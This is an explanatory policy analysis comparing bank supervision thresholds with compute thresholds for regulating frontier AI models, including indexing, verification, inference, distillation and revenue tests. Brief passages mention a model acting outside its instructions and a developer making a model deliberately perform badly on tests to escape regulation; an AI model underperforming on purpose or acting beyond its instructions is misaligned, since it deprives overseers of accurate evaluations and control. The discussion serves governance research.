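Bowman confirmed part of the plan on 6 October, saying the board would consider updating the fixed thresholds later in the year, along with a mechanism to adjust them every five years for inflation and growth. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader noted that she gave no replacement figures. In The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, TD Cowen analyst Jaret Seiberg welcomed the approach because banks would no longer face stricter supervision merely for growing as fast as the economy.

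A memo from the House Financial Services Committee (2025) lists a draft bill that would index the thresholds for Categories II, III and IV to nominal GDP. H.R. 6553, a House bill, describes such a mechanism in detail. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises legislation, the Federal Reserve would have to raise the statutory thresholds by April 2031 and every five years after that. Regulators would also have to adjust the thresholds in their own rules, starting in 2026. Adjustments could only raise the thresholds.

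The bill would round amounts of $100 billion or more up to the next multiple of $50 billion, which can raise a threshold by much more than GDP grows. If nominal GDP grew by 5 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, it would rise by 28 per cent in total. A $100 billion threshold would rise to $128 billion and then be rounded up to $150 billion, an increase of 50 per cent.

Rounding could also weaken the indicators other than size. The Federal Reserve set their threshold at $75 billion because that was a large share of a midsize bank's assets, and the share would stay the same if every threshold rose by 41.8 per cent. But the bill would round the resulting $106 billion up to $150 billion, the same as the new minimum size for Category IV, the lowest category. A bank with $160 billion of assets could then fund nearly all of them with short-term wholesale borrowing and remain in Category IV.

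| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tailoring thresholds of $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion | In force since 2019 |
| Increases to about $150 billion and $1 trillion | Reported from unnamed sources; apparently no published proposal |
| Adjustment of tailoring thresholds every five years | Announced as something the Federal Reserve would consider |
| H.R. 6553 | A bill, apparently not passed |
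| Yearly adjustment of G-SIB coefficients | Proposed in March 2026, not final |

H.R. 6553 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its supporters would then have to start again in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November, according to Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026). Democrats told Reuters that Congress had already weakened the rules in 2018 and that asset thresholds, though imperfect, are a simple way to decide how strictly to regulate banks. The Federal Reserve does not need their votes for its own plan.

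Raising a threshold could set off mergers. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion of assets announced only 33 acquisitions in the past decade, seven of them in 2025, and lawyers and bankers told Reuters that many of these banks had been waiting for higher thresholds. This is compatible with the evidence that banks buy others to jump over a threshold, since a bank may wait years before doing so. But if banks use the extra room mainly to merge, an adjustment meant to preserve their position relative to the threshold will produce larger banks.

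### How yearly indexing would work for G-SIBs

Automatic adjustment is routine in consumer law. For example, Ballard Spahr's *CFPB/Fed/OCC increase exemption thresholds for HPML appraisal requirement* (2026) reports that the loan size below which certain expensive mortgages are exempt from special appraisal rules will rise from $34,200 to $35,500 in 2027. The surcharge proposal of March 2026 would divide most coefficients by 1.2 once, then introduce yearly indexing for the largest banks.

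The Federal Reserve would divide average nominal GDP over the latest three years by the average over three base years, then lower the method 2 coefficients in proportion. If the rule took effect in 2027, the Federal Reserve would make the first adjustment in 2028 by comparing the average for 2025 to 2027 with the average for 2024 to 2026.

Suppose a bank has a method 2 score of 300, nominal GDP grows steadily by 5 per cent a year, and consumer prices rise by 3 per cent a year. After one year, its score would be as follows.

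| Growth in the bank's indicators | Score if indexed to nominal GDP | Score if indexed to prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 294 | 300 |
| 5 per cent | 300 | 306 |
| 8 per cent | 309 | 315 |

The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on indexing to prices, which would be consistent with other thresholds in its capital proposals. The two methods differ little after one year, but the difference accumulates. A bank that started with a score of 300 and grew as fast as the economy for ten years would still score 300 under GDP indexing, but about 364 under price indexing, so it would count as more dangerous and face a higher surcharge.

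If GDP fell in a recession and the coefficients rose to match, banks would need more capital just when the economy needed them to lend. The Federal Reserve would avoid this by leaving the coefficients unchanged when the three-year average of growth is negative.

According to Portfolio.hu, the largest banks asked the Federal Reserve to go further than the proposal and change the calculation so that they would look smaller relative to the whole economy. Bankers and lawyers did not expect major changes to the final text.

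### Whether harm shrinks with a bank's share of the economy

The Federal Reserve justifies GDP indexing by calling systemic risk "inherently a relative concept". A good argument for this is that the losses from a bank failure fall on other banks, the deposit insurance fund and sometimes taxpayers, whose resources tend to grow with the economy. A $20 billion loss is easier to absorb in a $30 trillion economy than in a $20 trillion one.

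However, a bank does not necessarily become less able to do harm as its share of GDP shrinks. Depositors left other midsize banks in March 2023 because those banks resembled SVB, and would have been just as alarmed by the resemblance if the economy had been a fifth larger. Withdrawals can also become faster, or funding less stable, while a bank's share of GDP stays the same.

Signature Bank's failure is evidence against treating every bank below an indexed threshold as harmless. A GDP-indexed threshold would have risen from $100 billion to about $120 billion by the end of 2022. Signature, with $110 billion, would have been below that even if it had had a holding company, yet officials protected all its depositors. They did the same for SVB that weekend, so it is hard to know how much damage Signature would have done by itself.

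Raising the threshold also delays supervision of a fast-growing bank. A bank growing at SVB's average rate between 2019 and 2021 would take about nine months to get from $100 billion to $150 billion. SVB's supervisors were already slow to adapt to its growth, and a higher threshold would have given them less time.

Indexing preserves whatever judgement lawmakers made at the start. If the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds were sensible in 2019, adjusting them for growth keeps them roughly sensible. But the 2023 bank failures suggest that $250 billion was too high, and indexing would keep that mistake and make it harder to notice, because nobody would have to defend the number again.

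### How compute thresholds drift in two directions

The largest AI training runs have grown far faster than any bank. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models (the most advanced of their time) grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, frontier models use 16 to 25 times as much compute as a threshold set at the frontier two years earlier.

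More recent figures are outside estimates, because most developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is around 25 times its estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so training compute grew close to fourfold a year. At such rates, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals only about 17 to 20 months of growth at the frontier.

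The growth in compute may not last. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists possible constraints, including rising costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of running very many processors in parallel. It also cites an estimate that, between 2026 and 2032, developers could use up the public text written by humans, though synthetic data may be able to replace some of it. A 2022 analysis expected growth in compute to be sustainable until some time between 2030 and 2040. Writing a fixed rate of growth into law would mean relying on one of these forecasts.

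Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. The same article cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: five to 14 months), which is close to threefold a year. Over that range, a developer could reach the same performance two years later with between about a third and one twenty-eighth of the original compute.

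Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the largest model has just reached it. If each year training runs grow fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the numbers change as follows.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed to match the largest model at the start | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

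After two years the threshold covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses a new model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which may be more capable than the one that originally worried lawmakers. If the original model was dangerous enough to need strict rules, leaving out the new one is a false exclusion.

The efficiency estimates are a rough guide to danger, because they are based on how well models predict text. A method that halves the compute needed for accurate prediction may reduce the compute needed to train a model that can plan a cyberattack by less than half, or by much more. Not every developer has the best methods, so some models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP will still be much weaker than the original.

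### How many models the thresholds cover

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). It also forecasts that more new models will exceed each threshold every year than the year before.

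The forecasts have wide ranges, and Kumar and Manning made them before developers released any 2026 models. The forecasts also count models rather than firms. Thirty models might come from ten developers, each of which can reuse much of its safety staff and documentation across its models. The number of banks above $50 billion is therefore a poor comparison, because each of those banks was a separate firm that had to comply.

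An increase in the number of models is not by itself a reason to raise the threshold. A model above 10^25 FLOP can do the same harm whether it is the largest in the world or the two hundredth. It may be less dangerous in practice if people have had time to prepare. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that frontier developers and others may be able to study a new ability and develop defences before it spreads. Growth at the frontier is not evidence that this has happened. Lawmakers have a good reason to relax the rules where it has, for example because software companies have fixed the weaknesses that such a model could find.

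### Three ways to update a compute threshold

**Delegated acts in the EU.** The Act requires the European Commission to keep the 10^25 threshold in line with the state of the art, including developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without asking the European Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

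Keeping up with the state of the art suggests a higher threshold, while algorithmic improvements suggest a lower one, and the Act does not specify which should take priority. The Commission also has no fixed date for a review, so it can wait for better evidence, but it can also put off an unpopular decision.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions, including the one that contains the threshold of 10^26 operations, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature is free not to pass them. Congress took eight years to change the $50 billion bank threshold. Delay matters more for compute, since the largest training runs may grow fivefold in a single year.

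**A threshold relative to the largest training run.** Lawmakers could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The regulator's workload would therefore stay stable without lawmakers having to amend the threshold repeatedly.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would make each developer's duties depend on its competitors, just as a bank's method 1 score depends on other banks. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the older model would no longer be covered, although it had not changed. If all developers trained more dangerous models at the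 same pace, the number of covered models would stay about the same and would not reflect the increased danger.

The regulator would also need reliable figures for the largest run, even if it took place in another country. The Basel Committee gets detailed reports from the banks in its sample, but AI regulators would often have to rely on estimates.

### Why one index cannot correct both drifts

An index multiplies a threshold by one number. After two years in the example above, lawmakers would have to multiply the threshold by 25 to cover only the frontier, or divide it by nine to keep covering the original level of ability. The two resulting thresholds are 225 times apart, and any threshold between them covers some models well behind the frontier and misses some that match the original level of ability. With the slower estimates, fourfold growth and a doubling of efficiency every nine months,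 they are still about 100 times apart.

Combining the two rates into one index would neither keep the threshold close to the largest training runs nor tie it to a fixed level of capability. Multiplying by five for growth and dividing by three for efficiency would raise the threshold by two-thirds each year, from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 after two years. It would then be a ninth of the compute used in the largest run and 25 times the compute needed to match the original model.

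Indexing the threshold to algorithmic efficiency alone would at least have a clear aim, but no official body publishes a series for it as the US government does for GDP, and errors would accumulate quickly. If regulators expected nominal GDP to grow by 4 per cent a year and it grew by 6 per cent, a bank threshold indexed to their forecast would be about 9 per cent too low after five years. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given result would fall about 20-fold at one end of Ho and colleagues' interval and about 4,000-fold at the other. A five-year adjustment is reasonable for banks, but a compute threshold adjusted that way could be wrong by a factor of about 200 before the first review.

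Lawmakers have to decide what a compute threshold is for before they decide how to update it. If they mainly fear unknown abilities in the newest models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, it should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce, until it covers so many developers that it no longer helps regulators decide which ones to examine. A law meant to deal with both dangers needs either two thresholds that move in opposite directions, or one threshold for frontier models and a separate test of what smaller models can do.

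## How training compute differs from bank assets as a measure of risk

A bank's total assets show roughly the most its depositors and lenders could lose directly if it failed. A solvent bank with $50 billion of assets owes them less than $50 billion, although the damage from its failure can spread further. Training compute doesn't set a similar limit on the harm a model could do. It measures the computation used to train a model, and lawmakers use it because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Inferring danger from compute therefore takes more steps than inferring it from assets, and each step can be wrong.

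### A firm's total and a model's total

Total consolidated assets measure the size of a whole firm and change daily, while training compute is a property of a single model and is largely fixed once training ends. A developer can add to it by training the model further but cannot reduce it.

Bank thresholds apply to the assets of the whole group, so ten subsidiaries with $30 billion each count as a $300 billion bank. A developer that trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each uses nine times the EU threshold in total, but no single model exceeds it. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) points out that many products pass work through several models in sequence. The rules at the time did not say whether to add up the compute of those models.

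She also asks how to count the training compute of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters to process each token (a small piece of text). Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the regulator counts only the parameters in use, and 3.6 × 10^25 if it counts them all. The EU threshold lies between the two. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the computers perform, so it fits a literal reading of the law better.

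Experts also disagree about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, the large run in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that the later stage, post-training, usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, and that other firms often repeat it on the same model. The EU counts both stages. The 1 per cent figure was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into post-training, so the EU's choice now looks better.

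A developer can also publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then copy the model and train it further, and nobody may know the total compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with published parameters only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities in October 2026. A bank supervisor deals with the firm that holds the risky assets, but an AI regulator who supervises the developer may have no contact with the people using the model.

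### Who checks the figure

Banks report their assets on standard forms, and examiners can inspect the records behind them. AI developers mostly calculate their own training compute. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may fail if firms decide for themselves whether it covers them. They cite earlier AI policy in New York under which few firms reported anything. Checking a developer's count may require monitoring the computers the developer uses.

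Heim and Koessler think cloud companies could verify how much compute a customer used to train a model. A cloud company knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. This is an advantage over capability tests, which may require access to the model itself. But this check does not work when a developer trains a model in its own data centre.

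Little is public about the compute used to train the leading 2026 models. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, by then a year old, probably mainly because developers had not disclosed larger ones. A rough chip count is public for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the model's training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 of these chips. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so outsiders cannot apply the formula.

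A chip count is consistent with a very wide range of training compute. Suppose each of 100,000 chips can perform up to 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. Chips usually work well below their top speed. When Epoch AI estimated other developers' costs, it assumed 15 to 35 per cent of that speed for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A 30-day run at 5 per cent of top speed would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 180-day run at 35 per cent would use about 1.4 × 10^27.

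Every figure in that range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but some are below the American threshold of 10^26. An outside estimate can therefore show that a very large model is covered, but not whether a model near a threshold is.

A developer's total computing capacity is no better a guide to risk. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models or serving customers.

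### What kind of harm the proxy stands for

A bank harms others mainly by failing. Its shareholders and managers usually lose money when it fails, which gives them some reason to prevent failure. An AI model can do harm while working as designed, for example by helping a user plan a cyberattack, or by acting outside its instructions. In either case, the developer may lose nothing and may not find out.

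Training compute indicates this kind of harm only indirectly, through a model's prediction errors and abilities. None of those links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

How much risk a model's abilities create depends partly on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks. All of these can change while the model's training compute stays the same.

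Hooker gives the example of two models with equal training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one without safety training is much more likely to help a criminal. Bank size has a similar weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a careful bank from a reckless one. But a larger bank can almost always lose more money, whereas a model trained with more compute is not always more capable.

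### How well compute predicts ability

Compute predicts ability best when developers use similar methods. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how test scores rose with pre-training compute across eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them over eight months in 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. The post then used this estimate to predict the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained with about ten times as much compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

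Across different developers and years, the relationship is much weaker. Hooker notes that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on one public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent.

These comparisons overstate the problem for compute thresholds because they compare models by parameters rather than compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. A small model can outperform a large one partly because its developer used more compute to train it.

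Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. The formulas relating compute to performance reliably predict only how well a model continues a text. Some practical skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with compute, but others erratically. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to when a dangerous skill will appear, which regulators need to know.

GPT-5 is the best recent evidence against ranking models by compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that such post-training methods can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on these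 methods needs $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

A tenfold saving in compute is as large as the difference between the European and American thresholds. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the best models, while some models with more compute were no better.

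*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article in Transformer, defended thresholds on the grounds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it no longer held in 2025.

The gap may since have narrowed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would make the whole run much larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also attributes the major gains of the previous months to more compute for reinforcement learning. The number of chips used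 for Astra fits Epoch AI's forecast but does not confirm it, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted.

No single figure can rank models on every danger. In September 2026, Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering result.

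### Compute used after training

Running a finished model is called inference. A user can often get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. This doesn't add to training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute rule attaches a duty to inference. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts.

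How far extra inference compute can make up for less training compute is uncertain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But it notes that the gains level off, so a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference. Training compute therefore still matters, though it determines less of a model's capability than it once did.

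*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of another's training compute and ten times its inference compute would get the same score.

Users choose the amount of inference after the developer has released the model, and each may choose differently, so a regulator can't know the score in advance. Inference is a little like a bank's promises to lend, which the $50 billion threshold also ignored. But unlike a bank, which knows how much it has promised, the developer of a published model has no record of how other people run it.

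### What failures and incidents can teach

When an insured American bank of any size fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes charge of it and calculates the loss. Almost none of the enhanced standards applied to Signature Bank, but its failure still became part of the evidence about where the threshold should be.

AI has no comparable record. Bommasani and colleagues describe a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that collects AI incidents mainly from press reports. The monitor can help people discover new kinds of harm, but because it depends on what journalists notice, it can't show how often models of a given size cause losses.

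Surveys are another possible source of evidence. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. This is mildly reassuring about the models released in that period. But three months is short, and a poll of individuals could easily miss a serious attack on a hospital or power company. It also couldn't link an incident to the amount of compute used to train the model involved.

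The new duties to report incidents will produce better data, but mainly about models above the thresholds. If only developers of those models have to report, regulators may learn that some covered models are harmless but not that some smaller ones are dangerous. The data would then support raising the threshold even if it was already too high. To avoid this, regulators would need reports about smaller models too. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which would help if the voluntary reports covered models of every size.

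### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker concluded in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. One biology model was already six times above the separate threshold for such models in Executive Order 14110, but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Hooker led Cohere For AI at the time, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, and some of the efficient small models in her paper came from Cohere. That is a reason to check her examples, but most of her argument does not depend on them.

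Part of the critique is now out of date. Hooker complained that no model in use exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that the rule therefore addressed only imagined future risks. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raised relevant problems but think she misjudged what a compute threshold is for. They think it should select models for closer examination, and that tests of what those models can do should then determine most of the safety measures. A crude measure does little harm if it leads only to further examination, as in the first stage of FSOC's 2012 procedure.

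The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can test a model's abilities only after training it and count its users only after releasing it. Some precautions have to be in place before then. A developer that has to protect a model from theft, for example, needs good security during training.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately make its model do badly on a test to avoid regulation, but if it cuts training compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model. When better methods reduce the compute needed, they call this natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, because a dangerous model below the threshold goes unnoticed either way.

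They expected post-training to improve models as much as using five to 20 times the training compute would, and suggested lowering the threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. Epoch AI's later estimate of a tenfold saving is within that range. This supports their view that post-training gains are limited, but it also means a threshold set without such a margin could already be too high.

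### Which objections defeat a filter

Suppose there are 200 models, ten of which are dangerous, and a threshold selects 40, including nine of the dangerous ones. If the law imposes all its duties on those 40, it burdens 31 harmless models. If it requires only further tests, it can exempt those 31 after testing. Either way, it misses one dangerous model. A threshold that only triggers further tests can therefore include many harmless models, as long as it misses few dangerous ones.

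| Objection | Compute as the final test | Compute as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Models with equal compute can differ greatly in danger | Serious: they get the same duties | Minor above the threshold: later tests can separate them |
| Some models with a lot of compute are weak | Serious: weak models get strict duties | Minor: it costs some unnecessary tests |
| Nobody can predict the compute at which a danger appears | Serious | Manageable if the threshold is low enough |
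| Better training methods and extra inference make smaller models dangerous | Serious | Serious: nobody tests the models below the threshold |
| Developers count compute differently or report it wrongly | Serious near the threshold | Serious near the threshold |

Most of Hooker's objections are decisive against using compute as the only measure of danger, but Heim and Koessler do not defend that use. The objections about efficient small models and inference are different because they concern dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and more testing of models above it would not find those.

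Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, makes training compute a less reliable measure of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers can use it to get comparable abilities with much less compute. For example, a developer could train a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then use its output to train a small one with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model would fall below the EU threshold unless the compute used to train the large model also counted. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether it should.

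Current laws also do more than filter models for testing. The EU requires every provider above its threshold to mitigate risks and maintain cybersecurity as well as test its models. Heim and Koessler hoped in 2024 that detailed codes would match the mitigation to test results, and that providers could leave the regime by showing that their models posed no systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines made leaving difficult, so the objections to using a threshold as the final test also partly apply to the EU rule.

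The EU is better prepared than the American states for models that a compute threshold wrongly excludes. Its threshold is lower, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The state laws use a higher threshold and give no official the power to add models below it. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would have excluded many of the best models of 2023 to 2025.

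## Criteria that AI rules and proposals add to compute

When bank regulators added other indicators to total assets in 2019, the new indicators could only move a bank into a stricter category. By contrast, the revenue test that American states have added to training compute can only exempt developers, because the full duties apply only to those that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million of annual revenue. The test reduces false inclusion but does not help cover dangerous models that need little compute.

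Other proposals would use research spending, number of users or capability test results. Some of these criteria could cover developers that a compute threshold misses, but each is harder to apply than it sounds.

### Four kinds of threshold and three tests

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI into four types:

- **Developer:** a property of the company, such as its revenue or number of employees
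- **Cost:** what went into the model, such as training compute or money
- **Model:** what the model can do, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities
- **Impact:** how widely people use the model, such as its number of commercial users

Each type has a precedent in another field. American employers with ten workers or fewer do not have to keep certain injury records. Chemical plants need a permit under the Clean Air Act if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, a limit that a laboratory can check. The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

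Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the type of criterion that fits the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare startups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability, and user numbers suit one meant to address large-scale disruption. They also ask when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because a developer cannot be expected to have followed rules on training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply.

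The table applies these tests to training compute and to the main criteria that could be added to it.

| Criterion | When known | Ease of measurement | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training | Fairly good methods, but disputes over what counts | Possible for whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
| Annual revenue | At the end of each year | Easy under ordinary accounting rules | Possible through audited accounts |
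| Spending on AI research | Budgeted in advance | Moderate, because firms must separate it from other spending | Harder, because accounts may not show it separately |
| Number of users | After release | Hard when people reach the model through other companies' products | Very hard for a model that anyone can download |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Hard, because experts disagree about which tests to trust | Possible with access to the model |

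The criteria that are easiest to apply early are the least useful for judging how dangerous a model is. For example, regulators cannot tell from a developer's financial accounts whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

### What $500 million of revenue adds

California's SB 53 had no revenue test until July 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added one at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Lawmakers then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations changing which developers the bill covered, and replaced it with the yearly recommendations to the legislature.

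New York's original RAISE Act instead defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state then replaced its test for large developers with California's revenue threshold. The changes made it easier to comply with both laws, but they also appear to have removed the rule for distilled models, one of the few provisions aimed at small models with the abilities of large ones.

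Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff, but a poor measure of danger. If a new company raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP before it had anything to sell, it would avoid the heavier duties because it had no revenue, although it could easily pay for them. In California, it would still have to publish details such as the model's supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but not a safety framework.

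The test also applies late to fast-growing companies because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer with $200 million of revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not face the full duties until January 2028, and it could release several models before then.

*More on SB 53*, a critique of the bill, points out that the law's $500 million revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with $30 billion of sales would face the full duties if it trained one model above 10^26 operations, while an AI company with $400 million of revenue and an identical model would not. Counting all revenue makes sense if the purpose is to impose costs only on firms that can bear them, but it makes no sense as a judgement about which model is more dangerous.

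It is also unclear how much protection startups need beyond the compute threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which already excludes most small companies. Unlike California, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants the regime to include startups that develop frontier models, so they can help write its rules. He considers the cost of taking part tiny compared with what they spend on compute.

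The New York law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists among these the firms that host models, build applications on them or access them through another company's service. A firm could run thousands of AI agents on another developer's model, with millions of people depending on them, and have no duties under the law.

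### The proposal to regulate developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose making the company the main target of regulation. They suggest that a law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

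Part of their case is that training compute will become harder to define. Large training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, they would have to decide whether running it counts as training. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model below the threshold with that design. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

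They also point out that many dangers come from how a company behaves. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems. Two of its models might also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a powerful agent might lack dangerous biological knowledge that one of the company's weaker models has. Regulators who examine one model at a time would miss that combination.

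An important part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is that AI services are more like banking than like drugs. A manufacturer's later actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one by one. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its internal processes fail. Similarly, attackers keep finding new ways to trick an AI model that is already in use, and the developer has to keep watching for them.

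This is a good argument for giving the company continuing duties, but a weaker one for choosing companies by their spending, because a law can supervise a whole company whichever threshold is used to select it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a compute trigger could be combined with company-wide duties, and call this a possible intermediate step. The combination would deal with one of their best examples, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models in 2024 but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Any OpenAI model above the threshold would have brought the company's smaller models under the same safety rules.

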